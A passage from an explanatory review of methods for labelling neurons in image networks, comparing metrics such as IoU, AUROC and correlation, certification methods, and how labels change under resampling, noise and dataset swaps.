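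La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU within a limited family. Formulas in this family use each concept at most once and are built by adding one concept at a time, which rules out formulas such as "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)". The connectives must also be ones, such as OR, AND and AND NOT, for which the combined formula never marks a pixel that neither part marks.

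The algorithm saves time by ruling out formulas without computing them. If $N$ is the number of pixels where the neuron fires, $I$ the number of those that the formula covers, and $E$ the number of other pixels it covers, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{I}{N+E}.$$

Suppose the neuron fires on 1,000 pixels. The current formula covers 300 of them and 500 where the neuron doesn't fire, and the concept "red" covers 200 of them and 900 where it doesn't. Joining the two with OR covers at most 500 firing pixels and at least 900 others, so the IoU can't exceed 500/1,900, or 0.26. If the search has already found a formula with an IoU of 0.30, it can discard this one without comparing masks. Similar bounds on the concepts that could still be added let it discard whole groups of longer formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin tighten the bounds by treating pixels with one annotation separately from pixels with several,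 because concepts can overlap only on the latter.

They report that the search takes about as long as earlier beam searches, and that 10–40% of the formulas beam search found were suboptimal when concepts overlapped. This matters to anyone who publishes compositional labels, because beam search gave those neurons the wrong formula even by the method's own standard.

The guarantee covers only the search on one probing dataset, with its annotations and firing threshold, and doesn't extend to new images. Sampling error can be a bigger problem for formulas than for single concepts. With 1,198 concepts, there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, which makes the generalisation bound on each score about 1.6 times as wide. A more thorough search is also better at finding formulas that fit by luck. The formula found by exact search always scores at least as high on the probing images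 as the one found by beam search, but it may score lower on new images. It is therefore useful to combine La Rosa and Gilpin's method with a test on held-out images.

### Certificates against edits to the dataset

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove a form of stability for circuits rather than neuron labels. A circuit is a set of neurons or connections in a network that is supposed to be enough for a particular task, such as recognising crocodiles. Researchers find it by running examples of the task through the network and keeping the components that matter most, so they often get a different circuit when they use different examples.

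*Certified Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds a layer of random sampling to any such discovery method. For image networks, the procedure is as follows.

1. Take 50 images of one class.
2. Delete each image with probability 0.6 and find the circuit from those that remain. Do this 1,000 times.
3. Include a neuron if the evidence shows that its probability of selection is above 95%, and exclude it if that probability is below 5%.
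4. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the neuron out of the final circuit.

The reasoning behind the certificate is short. Suppose someone changes $r$ images in the dataset. Whenever the random deletion happens to remove all the changed images, the discovery method sees exactly what it would have seen before. This has probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, where $p_{\text{del}}$ is the deletion probability. The probability of selecting a neuron can therefore fall by at most $1-p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. If it was above $\tau$ before the change, it stays above one half as long as

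$$r \;\le\; \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}.$$

With $\tau=0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}}=0.6$, this gives 1.17, so the certificate covers a single edit to the 50 images. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one image, and the new image can be any image.

Anani and colleagues state in their theorem that a certified neuron stays certified after the edit, but their proof only shows that it keeps a majority of the votes. The stronger claim does not hold for every discovery method. Suppose a method selects a neuron unless one particular image is in the sample. Without that image in the dataset, the neuron gets 100% of the votes. After someone adds it, 60% of the samples will lack it, so the neuron gets about 60% of the votes. This is still a majority but far below 95%, so the procedure abstains and the certified circuit changes.

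The paper reports that on ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, the average accuracy of circuits for ImageNet classes rises from 83% to 95%, while their size falls from 70% of the neurons to 34%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, accuracy rises from 60% to 94%. The paper's headline figure of 56% expresses this gain relative to the original accuracy. A simple majority vote over the same samples does worse, so abstention helps beyond the effect of averaging. On a vision transformer, however, the peak accuracies differ by no more than about two points.

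Anani and colleagues measure these accuracies only on images of each circuit's own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would get a perfect score on crocodiles. The complete network gets 7% on ImageNet-A, so a pruned network that gets 94% may partly have become biased towards the class rather than better at recognising it. The certified circuits also get 98% on ImageNet-O, even though its images show objects outside ImageNet's classes. Tests on images of other classes would show whether the circuits have this bias.

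The other headline figure, 80% fewer components, comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the task of completing a range of years. The circuit shrinks from 4% of the connections to 0.8% with no loss of accuracy. For this task, Anani and colleagues delete each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99, which gives a certificate for up to 59 edits. But about 37% of the samples would contain no prompts at all. Unless the program redraws these empty samples, a connection can reach 95% of the votes only if the program selects it even without data.

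The same method would work for a neuron's label. Instead of asking whether a neuron is in the circuit, the user asks whether "bus" wins, and reports the label only if it wins in more than 95% of the random samples. The dependence that undermines BE's theorem is harmless here, because the claim concerns small edits to this dataset, not a new draw from its source. For 50,000 probing images, the trade-off would look like this:

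| Deletion probability | Images left per run, on average | Edits covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 59 |
| 0.999 | 50 | 597 |

Protection against one edit in 50,000 images is of little use unless someone is trying to manipulate the label. Covering 59 edits leaves only 500 images per run. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a heron, about 60% of the runs contain no heron, so with a metric that needs positive examples, "heron" could never get a certificate, however well the label described the neuron. Even 597 edits are few compared with a new sample or a dataset from another source, where every image changes.

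### Certificates for recovered features

In a preprint from late 2026, *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar try to certify the features of sparse autoencoders when the autoencoder itself changes. They use artificial data whose true features are known, and count a feature as recovered if the cosine of the angle between its direction and that of some autoencoder component is above a threshold. If the cosine is 0.97 and the threshold is 0.90, the feature must still count as recovered after any change that moves the component by less than 0.07. Their certificates refine this argument.

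The work has had no peer review, and AI agents drafted most of it, including the proofs. The "independent blind reviewer" that checked the proofs was also an AI agent. The authors say that no mathematician besides themselves has verified the proofs.

In Tajfar and Tajfar's tests, the certificates were never wrong, but they were informative only for small changes. They trained the same small autoencoder three times with different random seeds, and no feature received a non-trivial certificate between runs. At the standard threshold, 55% of the 384 features counted as recovered in some runs but not in others. The features' average best cosine, which doesn't depend on a threshold, changed by at most 0.0054.

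Users can't apply these certificates directly to a neuron's label because the certificates require the true features, which nobody knows for a real network. The instability still matters to anyone who labels autoencoder features. All the other methods in this section hold the network and its units fixed, but a label that is certain for one autoencoder may have no counterpart in another.

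## Tests in which the right label is known

Tajfar and Tajfar could check their certificates because they had made the data themselves and so knew the true features. Researchers can test neuron labels similarly, using artificial neurons or the few real neurons trained to detect a particular concept. Such tests can show whether a metric ranks the right label first, which bounds on sampling error do not show.

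### Simulated neurons

Yan and colleagues simulated a neuron and a concept by fixing how often each combination of firing and presence occurs. They did this for a regular concept, present in 5% of images, and for a rare one, present in 0.1%:

| | Regular concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires, concept present | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Neuron fires, concept absent | 0.02 | 0.0491 |
| Neuron silent, concept present | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
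| Neuron silent, concept absent | 0.93 | 0.9499 |

The neuron fires on 5% of images in both cases. The proportions for the rare concept are the same as in the earlier worked example with 50,000 images.

These probabilities determine the true value of every metric. Yan and colleagues drew a random dataset from them, calculated each metric on it and recorded its error relative to the true value. They repeated this 1,000 times and plotted the 95% quantile of the error, which one dataset in twenty exceeds, against dataset size.

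Accuracy had the smallest error for both concepts. For the regular concept, AUROC came second, followed by IoU, recall and precision, which had similar errors. For the rare concept, AUROC and recall had much larger errors than precision and IoU. This is expected from the effective sample sizes, since out of 50,000 images, recall depends on only 50 and precision on 2,500.

The theoretical rates don't predict AUROC's second place for the regular concept, because AUROC's rate is slightly worse than recall's. AUROC probably came second because the simulation gave half credit for tied pairs, as standard software does. For a neuron that is either on or off, AUROC is then the average of recall and the share of images without the concept on which the neuron is off. That share hardly varies between datasets, so AUROC has about half the error of recall. But averaging also makes the difference in AUROC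 between two labels half their difference in recall, so the smaller error doesn't make the labels easier to tell apart.

In a second simulation, Yan and colleagues tested the search over a list of concepts. They generated 1,000 concepts with frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.01% and 10%, and drew each concept's overlap with the neuron at random between zero and the largest possible value. They then selected the concept with the highest measured score and calculated how far its true score fell short of the best true score in the list. The 95% quantile of this shortfall, taken over 1,000 repetitions, shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for every metric. It was smallest for accuracy and second smallest for AUROC.

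Yan and colleagues take this as support for their theorem, but it is a weak test because almost any average of independent data converges at $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem adds a account of how the error bound grows with the number of concepts searched, $|C|$, which the simulation did not test because it kept $|C|$ fixed.

The plot also shows the shortfall in each metric's own units, which makes accuracy look better than it is. Half of the simulated concepts have frequencies below about 0.32%, so their accuracies lie within 0.0032 of 0.95. Mistaking one of them for another lowers accuracy by at most 0.0064 but can lower recall by almost 1. Comparing how often each metric found the best concept would have been fairer, but the plot doesn't show this.

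Yan and colleagues also tested five metrics that use the neuron's full range of activations. Besides AUROC and WPMI, these were:

- correlation between activation and concept;
- mean activation difference, the average activation on images with the concept minus the average on images without it;
- AUPRC, the area under the curve that shows precision against recall as the cut-off moves.

They drew artificial activations from two bell curves, centred on 1 for images with the concept and on 0 for the rest, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5. The concept was present in 0.2% of images. They estimated the true values from a million examples, and the errors again shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

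Yan and colleagues repeated the test on real neurons from the output layer of ResNet-50, where each neuron's right label is the ImageNet class it stands for. Most metrics converged at the same rate as before. AUROC did much better than on the artificial data, which they attribute to how well these neurons separate their own class from the others. This makes sense, because an AUROC close to 1 has little room to vary. Their runs of CLIP-Dissect with 100 to 50,000 images used hidden neurons with no known right label, so they are a different kind of evidence.

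### A small error in an uninformative score

For the rare concept, the right label has a true accuracy of 0.9508. A label that is never present has 0.9500. The reason is easy to see if we start from the second label. It agrees with the neuron on the 95% of images where the neuron is silent. Each image with the concept then adds an agreement if the neuron fires and removes one if it doesn't. If $\rho$ is the frequency of the concept and $R$ its recall,

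$$\text{accuracy} = 0.95 + \rho\,(2R-1).$$

When $\rho$ is small, the accuracy stays close to 0.95 whatever the recall. Now suppose a concept is present in 10% of images, including every image on which the neuron fires. Its recall and IoU are both 0.5, so it is too broad but clearly related to the neuron, as "animal" could be for a neuron that fires on pets. Its accuracy is exactly 0.95, the same as for a concept that never occurs.

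To judge a metric, we therefore have to compare its error with the difference it needs to detect. Suppose there are 50,000 images and a wrong label that is as rare as the right one but unrelated to the neuron, so that the neuron fires on 5% of its images. The simulated probabilities and a normal approximation give the following:

| Metric | Right label | Unrelated label | Difference | 95% error | Difference ÷ error |
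|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9508 | 0.9491 | 0.0017 | 0.0019 | 0.9 |
| Precision | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 3.3 |
| IoU | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 3.3 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 10 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 10 |

This roughly reverses the ranking by speed of convergence. AUROC and recall have the largest errors, but the differences they are used to detect are much larger still. Yan and colleagues suggest replacing AUROC with another metric when a concept is rare, because this can reduce the generalisation gap. In this example, however, any of the faster-converging metrics would make it harder to separate the right label from an unrelated one.

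Accuracy works better than the table suggests when the user compares two labels on the same images. Most of its error comes from images that contain neither concept, and this error cancels because it affects both scores equally. If the concepts are equally rare, accuracy ranks them the same way recall does. It fails when concepts differ in frequency, or when the user wants to know whether the best label is any good. Theorem 3.1 bounds each score separately, so its bound doesn't account for the cancellation. In the worked example, its bound for accuracy was 0.010, about six times the difference in score between the right label and an unrelated one.

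### Removing and adding labels

An unrelated label is an easy mistake to detect. Labels that are slightly too broad or too narrow are harder, as the pets neuron of Oikarinen and colleagues shows. That neuron fires on three of six animal images, two of dogs and one of a cat:

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
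| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Recall gives full marks to "dog" and "cat", which are too specific, and precision gives full marks to "animal", which is too generic. Only IoU is highest for "pet" alone. (As before, the paper's own names for recall and precision are the other way round.)

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two general tests of a metric. Both start from a neuron and its correct concept. The Missing Labels test deletes each of the concept's labels with probability one half, which makes the concept too specific. The Extra Labels test adds the concept to randomly chosen images until it is about twice as common, which makes it too generic. The score should fall in both tests. They rescaled all scores to the range 0 to 1 and counted the share of neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001.

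They ran the tests on eight groups of real units from image and language models. These included output neurons, hidden neurons and linear probes, which are weighted sums of neurons trained to detect a concept. They also simulated ideal neurons that fire exactly when the concept is present, with frequencies from 0.01% to about 50%. A metric passes if its score falls in more than 90% of cases in both tests, on average, for real and for ideal neurons. The table gives the averages for real units:

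| Metric | Score fell when labels were missing | Score fell when labels were added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | fail |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100% | fail |
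| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fail |

Of the 18 metrics tested, only the top five in the table passed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and equals $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Correlation and cosine similarity are also closely related, since correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting the mean from both the activations and the concept values.

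Recall's 46% on missing labels reflects chance. If someone deletes half of the bus labels at random, the neuron fires on about the same share of the images still labeled as buses, so recall randomly rises or falls slightly. For an ideal neuron, recall stays at exactly 1.

Missing labels lower AUROC, but only slightly if the concept is rare. Suppose an ideal neuron's concept has frequency $\rho$ and half of its labels are missing. The unlabelled images now count as negatives, although they activate the neuron as strongly as the positives do. They make up only about $\rho/2$ of all negatives, and each tied pair counts as half correct, so the AUROC falls by about $\rho/4$. At a frequency of 0.001, the AUROC falls by 0.00025, whereas the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. This helps explain why INVERT's formulas had an almost perfect average AUROC but a tiny average IoU. AUROC barely falls when a formula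 covers only a few of the images that activate the neuron.

Results for WPMI, a version of CLIP-Dissect's score, depend on its settings. In the Extra Labels test, its score fell for all the hidden neurons but none of the output neurons in two language models. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute such failures to settings like a small weight for the penalty on common words, and advise against the metric because users have no good way to choose these settings.

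The required fall of 0.001 is arbitrary, and some of the percentages depend on it. For an ideal neuron with a concept frequency of 0.001, doubling the labels lowers accuracy by 0.001 on average, so accuracy passed in 48% of the runs. On the output neurons of a vision transformer, accuracy passed the added-labels test for 99.9% of neurons when the required fall was 0.0001, but for only 6% when it was 0.01. The five passing metrics stayed above 90% throughout this range. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter definition, which requires a metric's score to fall by at least some fixed amount at every concept frequency. IoU meets this definition, with a fall of 0.5 in both tests, but accuracy can't, because its fall shrinks towards zero as the concept frequency does.

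Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, because real labeling mistakes aren't random subsets of the right concept. The same five metrics passed.

The output neurons of a network trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, are an exception to the averages. For them, IoU and F1 detected missing labels in only 57% of cases, and AUPRC in 84%. Only correlation and cosine similarity stayed above 90% in both tests for all eight groups. IoU may have failed because the firing threshold was very high. If a neuron fires on only a few of the images with a concept, the images with the concept make up nearly the whole union, and IoU behaves like recall. This supports trying several thresholds before relying on IoU.

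### Which metrics find the right label

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. To compare the metrics further, Oikarinen and colleagues took units with known concepts and scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label. Most pairs are wrong, and a good metric scores the correct ones above all the others. They measured how well each metric did this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for perfect separation and close to 0 for random scores.

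Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 across the set-ups, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), IoU (0.81), recall (0.80), AUROC (0.76), accuracy (0.72) and precision (0.67). The test pools all neurons, so a metric's scores must also be comparable between neurons. If they aren't, the metric could get a lower result even when it puts the right label first for every neuron.

The results for one vision transformer show what makes the task hard. Oikarinen and colleagues began with its 1,000 output neurons and the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then added 400 units and labels for broader categories, so the list contained both "dog" and specific breeds. Finally, they replaced the dataset's annotations with estimates from SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP.

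| Metric | Classes only, true annotations | With broader categories, true annotations | With broader categories, SigLIP estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

With 1,000 separate classes, nearly every metric is almost perfect, so a test of this kind says little about which one to use. Precision collapses once the list includes broader categories, because "dog" and "animal" are present in every image that makes a terrier neuron fire. (It recovers with SigLIP's estimates, probably because SigLIP often misses a broad category such as "animal" in a picture of a terrier, which breaks the tie.)

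Switching to SigLIP lowers the scores for correlation, IoU, recall and AUROC more than the broader categories do, and lowers the score for accuracy by about as much. With true annotations, the lowest of these five scores is 0.79, for accuracy. With SigLIP's estimates, correlation scores 0.70, and the best metric, AUPRC, scores 0.75. Users of CLIP-based methods may therefore gain more from checking the concept annotations than from changing the metric. None of the bounds on sampling error cover mistakes in the annotations.

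Cosine similarity has a weakness that neither test reveals. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a network trained to recognise the attributes of birds. Cosine similarity's score in this comparison dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, according to their table (their text gives slightly different figures), while the scores of all other metrics stayed the same. A constant shift in a hidden neuron's activation has no functional importance because the next layer can compensate for it. They therefore recommend correlation instead.

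Correlation also needs a representative sample of inputs. To save money, some researchers who label language-model neurons calculate it on a sample in which half of the inputs are those that activate the neuron most strongly. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, correlation detected added labels in only 60% of cases. Such a sample contains few of the inputs that would show that a label is too broad.

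Combining two metrics with opposite weaknesses can sometimes produce a good one. AUROC treats the concept as the truth and the activation as the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues also calculated it the other way round, with the neuron's firing as the truth, and took the harmonic mean of the two scores. The combined metric passed both tests on ideal neurons. On the vision transformer with broader categories and true annotations, it scored 0.90, compared with 0.81 for AUROC alone. They consider these results preliminary, but INVERT's users could apply the combined metric to its labels without collecting new data.

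### Labelling methods on output neurons

Output neurons can also test a complete labelling method. In 2022, Oikarinen and Weng used them to compare CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, 267 of the 365 output neurons stood for scenes that were also in Broden's list of concepts. Both methods used Broden's images and concepts. CLIP-Dissect gave the exact name for 58% of these neurons and Network Dissection for 44%, even though only Network Dissection had access to the human annotations.

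So each method mislabelled at least four in ten of these neurons, although the right answer was on the list. The test is somewhat strict, since it counts a near-synonym as an error. For ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng instead measured how similar the label was in meaning to the class name, using a language model that turns phrases into vectors. A score of 1 means identical vectors. The choice of concept set had a large effect:

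| Method | Concept set | Similarity to class name |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | 0.30 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 English words | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect | the 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.97 |

All rows use the ImageNet validation images except Network Dissection, which used Broden's. CLIP-Dissect's similarity is 0.97 when the list consists of the 1,000 right answers, but it drops to 0.53 with a general list of words. Many ImageNet classes are specific breeds or two-word names that a list of common single words doesn't contain. Nobody has a list of right answers for a hidden layer, so 0.53 is the better guide to ordinary use.

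### Testing a label with generated images

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, propose a test that works for labels outside any annotated dataset. They use a text-to-image model to generate pictures of the label, and run these through the network along with ordinary images as a control. They calculate the AUROC, which is how often a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control image does. They also report the difference in mean activation between the two sets, divided by the standard deviation on the control images.

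The validation of the test used 50 output neurons in each of four image classifiers. The true class names had average AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. These averages are far apart, but the scores for random names had a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the scores are roughly normal, one random name in six would reach about 0.7, so a moderately high score for one neuron is weak evidence for its label.

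Kopf and colleagues then applied the test to neurons in the second-to-last layer, where nobody knows the right label. On ResNet-50, INVERT's labels had an average AUROC of 0.96 and CLIP-Dissect's 0.95. MILAN, a method that trains a network to write free-form descriptions, scored 0.44, no better than random names. On a vision transformer, INVERT averaged 0.89, CLIP-Dissect 0.78 and MILAN 0.53. The comparison favours INVERT because it chooses labels by AUROC. MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas" that are difficult to turn into useful pictures, which puts it at a disadvantage. Across the layers of ResNet-18, scores were generally lower in earlier layers, and this trend was clearer for the mean activation difference than for AUROC.

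Both of CoSy's metrics fail the Missing Labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid with generated images. CoSy treats every control image as lacking the concept, although some contain it, so its concept labels are incomplete. A metric that reacts to missing labels would penalise even a correct description, so CoSy has to use metrics that don't react to them. These metrics can't detect a description that is too specific. If a neuron responds to both snow and dogs, generated pictures of snowmobiles could give the description "snowmobile" an excellent score.

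### How much of the activation a label predicts

A stricter test is to predict the neuron's activation from its label. In their 2024 paper on linear explanations, Oikarinen and Weng did this for every neuron in the second-to-last layer of several networks. They used a SigLIP model to estimate the probability that each image contained the labelled concept, then calculated the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's actual activations. For ResNet-50, they used 10,000 images that their own method had not used to choose its labels.

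They compared existing methods with their own, which describes each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. To find this sum, they fitted a regression that sets most weights to zero and then added the most useful of the remaining concepts one at a time, up to ten. They estimated whether each concept was present either from the dataset's labels or with a smaller SigLIP model than the one used for testing.

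| Method | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | ResNet-18 (Places365) |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Weighted sum, dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.19 means that the label accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in activation, and one of 0.38 about 14%. Some of the shortfall comes from SigLIP, which may not recognise a concept from its name. Oikarinen and Weng give the example of "leporid", a category that includes rabbits. The version with SigLIP labels may also benefit from similarities between the two SigLIP models, though its advantage remained when Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels with a different family of models.

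These low correlations can coexist with the high scores in CoSy, where CLIP-Dissect's labels for the same layer of ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 0.95. The artificial data that Yan and colleagues drew from two bell curves has a true AUROC of about 0.97, but the correlation between concept and activation is only 0.09. Although the concept reliably raises the activation, it is present in just 0.2% of images, and nearly all of the variation in activation occurs among the others. A high AUROC is enough for a user who wants to know whether buses activate a neuron, but a user who wants to know what the neuron is doing on a typical image needs a high correlation.

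Whether the remaining variation matters depends on how the network uses it. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. CLIP-Dissect chooses its labels from that top 0.2%. Weaker activations can have a different meaning. Neuron 136 in one of the last layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals, which the labels from existing methods leave out.

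Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each neuron's activations with the values predicted from its label. Their score is 1 if this leaves the network's loss unchanged on every image, and 0 if the prediction does no better than the neuron's average activation. CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.02 on average, while the weighted sums scored 0.04 with dataset labels and 0.07 with SigLIP. This test is closer to the causal sense of faithfulness, and by its standard all of these descriptions leave out most of what the neuron contributes.

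### Why output neurons are easier

Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones, so their ranking of metrics may not hold for hidden neurons. Training pushes each output neuron to respond only to one class, which people named in advance. In most of these tests, the activations also pass through a softmax, so a high value for one class forces the others down. A hidden neuron has no such target and can respond to several unrelated things, or to a pattern that has no name, as long as later layers can use it.

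Output neurons are therefore rarely the hardest cases, such as neurons with two functions or neurons whose best description isn't in the concept set. A method can do well on output neurons without being able to handle either case. The network trained on bird attributes is a slightly better model of a hidden layer, because its labelled neurons stand for properties such as wing colour rather than whole classes. But each of these neurons, too, was trained on one named concept.

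Researchers must decide which label is right for a hidden neuron before they can run a test. In their Missing and Extra Labels tests, Oikarinen and colleagues took the concept with the highest IoU as correct for two hidden layers. IoU then detected almost every label change in those layers, but the researchers had also used IoU to choose the correct labels. Their explanation that metrics fail because concepts are rare is better supported, since it follows from the formulas and applies to any kind of neuron.

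## What happens to labels when the probing data change

One way to test a neuron's label is to change the probing data and see whether the label stays the same. This doesn't require knowing the right label, which is unknown for most hidden neurons, so the test works on the neurons people want to label. A stable label may still be wrong, though, and some changes are harmless, as when "bus" becomes "coach". The mildest version of the test redraws images from the same dataset, while harsher versions alter the images or replace the whole dataset.

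### Resampling the same images

Yan and colleagues ran their bootstrap procedure (BE), which labels a neuron again on each of many resamples, with both CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection. They used three image networks: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-base and ViT-B/16. The last is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and exchanges information between them in every layer. For each neuron they measured how often the most frequent label won, and how many different labels it took to cover 90% of the runs. These are the averages:

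| Network | Top label's share, CLIP-Dissect | Top label's share, Network Dissection | Labels for 90% of runs, CLIP-Dissect | Labels for 90% of runs, Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% | 3.11 | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% | 5.93 | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 53.7% | 27.8% | 5.61 | 6.99 |

The shares also limit how often two resamples of the same images agree. If a neuron's labels appear in shares $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ of the runs, two independent runs give the same label with probability $\sum_i s_i^2$, which lies between $s_1^2$ and $s_1$. For Network Dissection, the average agreement is therefore between 83% and 91% on the vision transformer and at most 28% on ConvNeXt. Two fresh datasets from the same source would agree even less often, for the reasons given earlier.

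An average top share of 67% could come from a layer in which every label is unstable, or from one in which most labels never change and a few change in almost every run. Users who want to rely on a particular label need that neuron's top share.

In their first experiment, on ResNet-50, Yan and colleagues noticed that Network Dissection gave steadier labels than CLIP-Dissect. They suggested this might be because only Network Dissection uses where in the image a unit fires. They also noticed that CLIP-Dissect tended to give abstract labels, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". A concept list with many loosely related words probably produces more near-ties, which could explain part of the difference. In later examples on ResNet-50, they gave both methods the images and concepts from Broden.

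The ConvNeXt and vision transformer results are both hard to reconcile with the localisation idea. Network Dissection uses locations on ConvNeXt too, yet its top label wins only about half as often as CLIP-Dissect's. Network Dissection doesn't support transformers, so Yan and colleagues mapped each embedding back to its patch to make a grid. Because patches exchange information, the values at one patch in the last layer may reflect something elsewhere in the image. Locations should therefore be less informative in the transformer than in the convolutional networks, yet its labels were the steadiest of all. Localisation may still help on ResNet-50, but something else must account for most of the variation between networks.

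Stability probably depends on the size of the margin between the top concepts' scores relative to the sampling error. If ConvNeXt's units match no Broden concept well, many concepts will have similar low scores, and a slightly different set of images will reorder them. If the transformer's units fire on broad areas that one common concept happens to cover, such as "wall", that concept could win nearly every run even though the match is poor. Plotting each neuron's top share against its IoU would test both guesses. It would also show how many of the unstable labels fall below Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, since the method wouldn't report those.

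### Noise too faint to see

Resampling changes which images are used but not the images themselves. Srivastava and colleagues instead kept the same images and added random noise to them. In the mildest case they highlight, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Even at a standard deviation of 0.05, the images look unchanged.

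They tested Network Dissection and MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions, on VGG16, an older convolutional network that they took in a version trained on scenes. In its last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons, noise in every probing image changed this share of the labels:

| Standard deviation of noise | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
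| 0.03 | 10.4% | 35.9% |
| 0.04 | 13.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 can change the labels of "up to 28%" of neurons. That figure is for MILAN, and the same noise had less than a quarter of that effect on Network Dissection. Srivastava and colleagues did not test CLIP-Dissect.

MILAN's figures also depend on a rule for deciding when two descriptions differ. Srivastava and colleagues used a language model to score how similar the old and new descriptions were, and counted a score of 0.642 or less as a change. They chose this cut-off by reading 500 pairs and balancing false positives against false negatives. "Plants" and "green grass" score 0.49, so they count as different. Some of MILAN's changes are therefore probably rewordings that a reader would hardly notice, while a change from "bus" to "bed" in Network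 Dissection is clearly a change in meaning.

Labels in deeper layers changed more often. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 changed none of Network Dissection's labels in the two earliest layers tested, under 1% in the third, 6% in the fourth and 18% in the last. Bernoulli noise, which takes only two values, changed 42% of the labels in the last layer at the same nominal level. Adding noise to only a fifth of the images still changed 4.5% of Network Dissection's labels and 16% of MILAN's.

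The labelling method may not be at fault in these cases. The clean and noisy images have the same annotations $c(x)$, but the noise passes through the network and changes the activations $f(x)$. A new label may therefore correctly describe how the neuron responds to noisy images. The change is still a problem for the user, who sees the same buses in both versions and would expect a label such as "bus" to hold for both.

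Faint noise seems to change Network Dissection's labels less than redrawing the images does. When BE redrew the images for ResNet-50, about 21% of its runs gave a label other than the neuron's usual one, while noise at 0.02 changed 6% of labels on VGG16. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that many labels survive the noise because the same images are still there to support them. Random noise is also a mild test, since deliberately designed changes to under a tenth of the images can alter most labels in the deeper layers.

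### One set of neurons, two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran Network Dissection twice on the second-to-last layer of the same network, a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. They used images from ADE20k (19,733 images) for one run and Pascal (10,103 images) for the other. Both datasets are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

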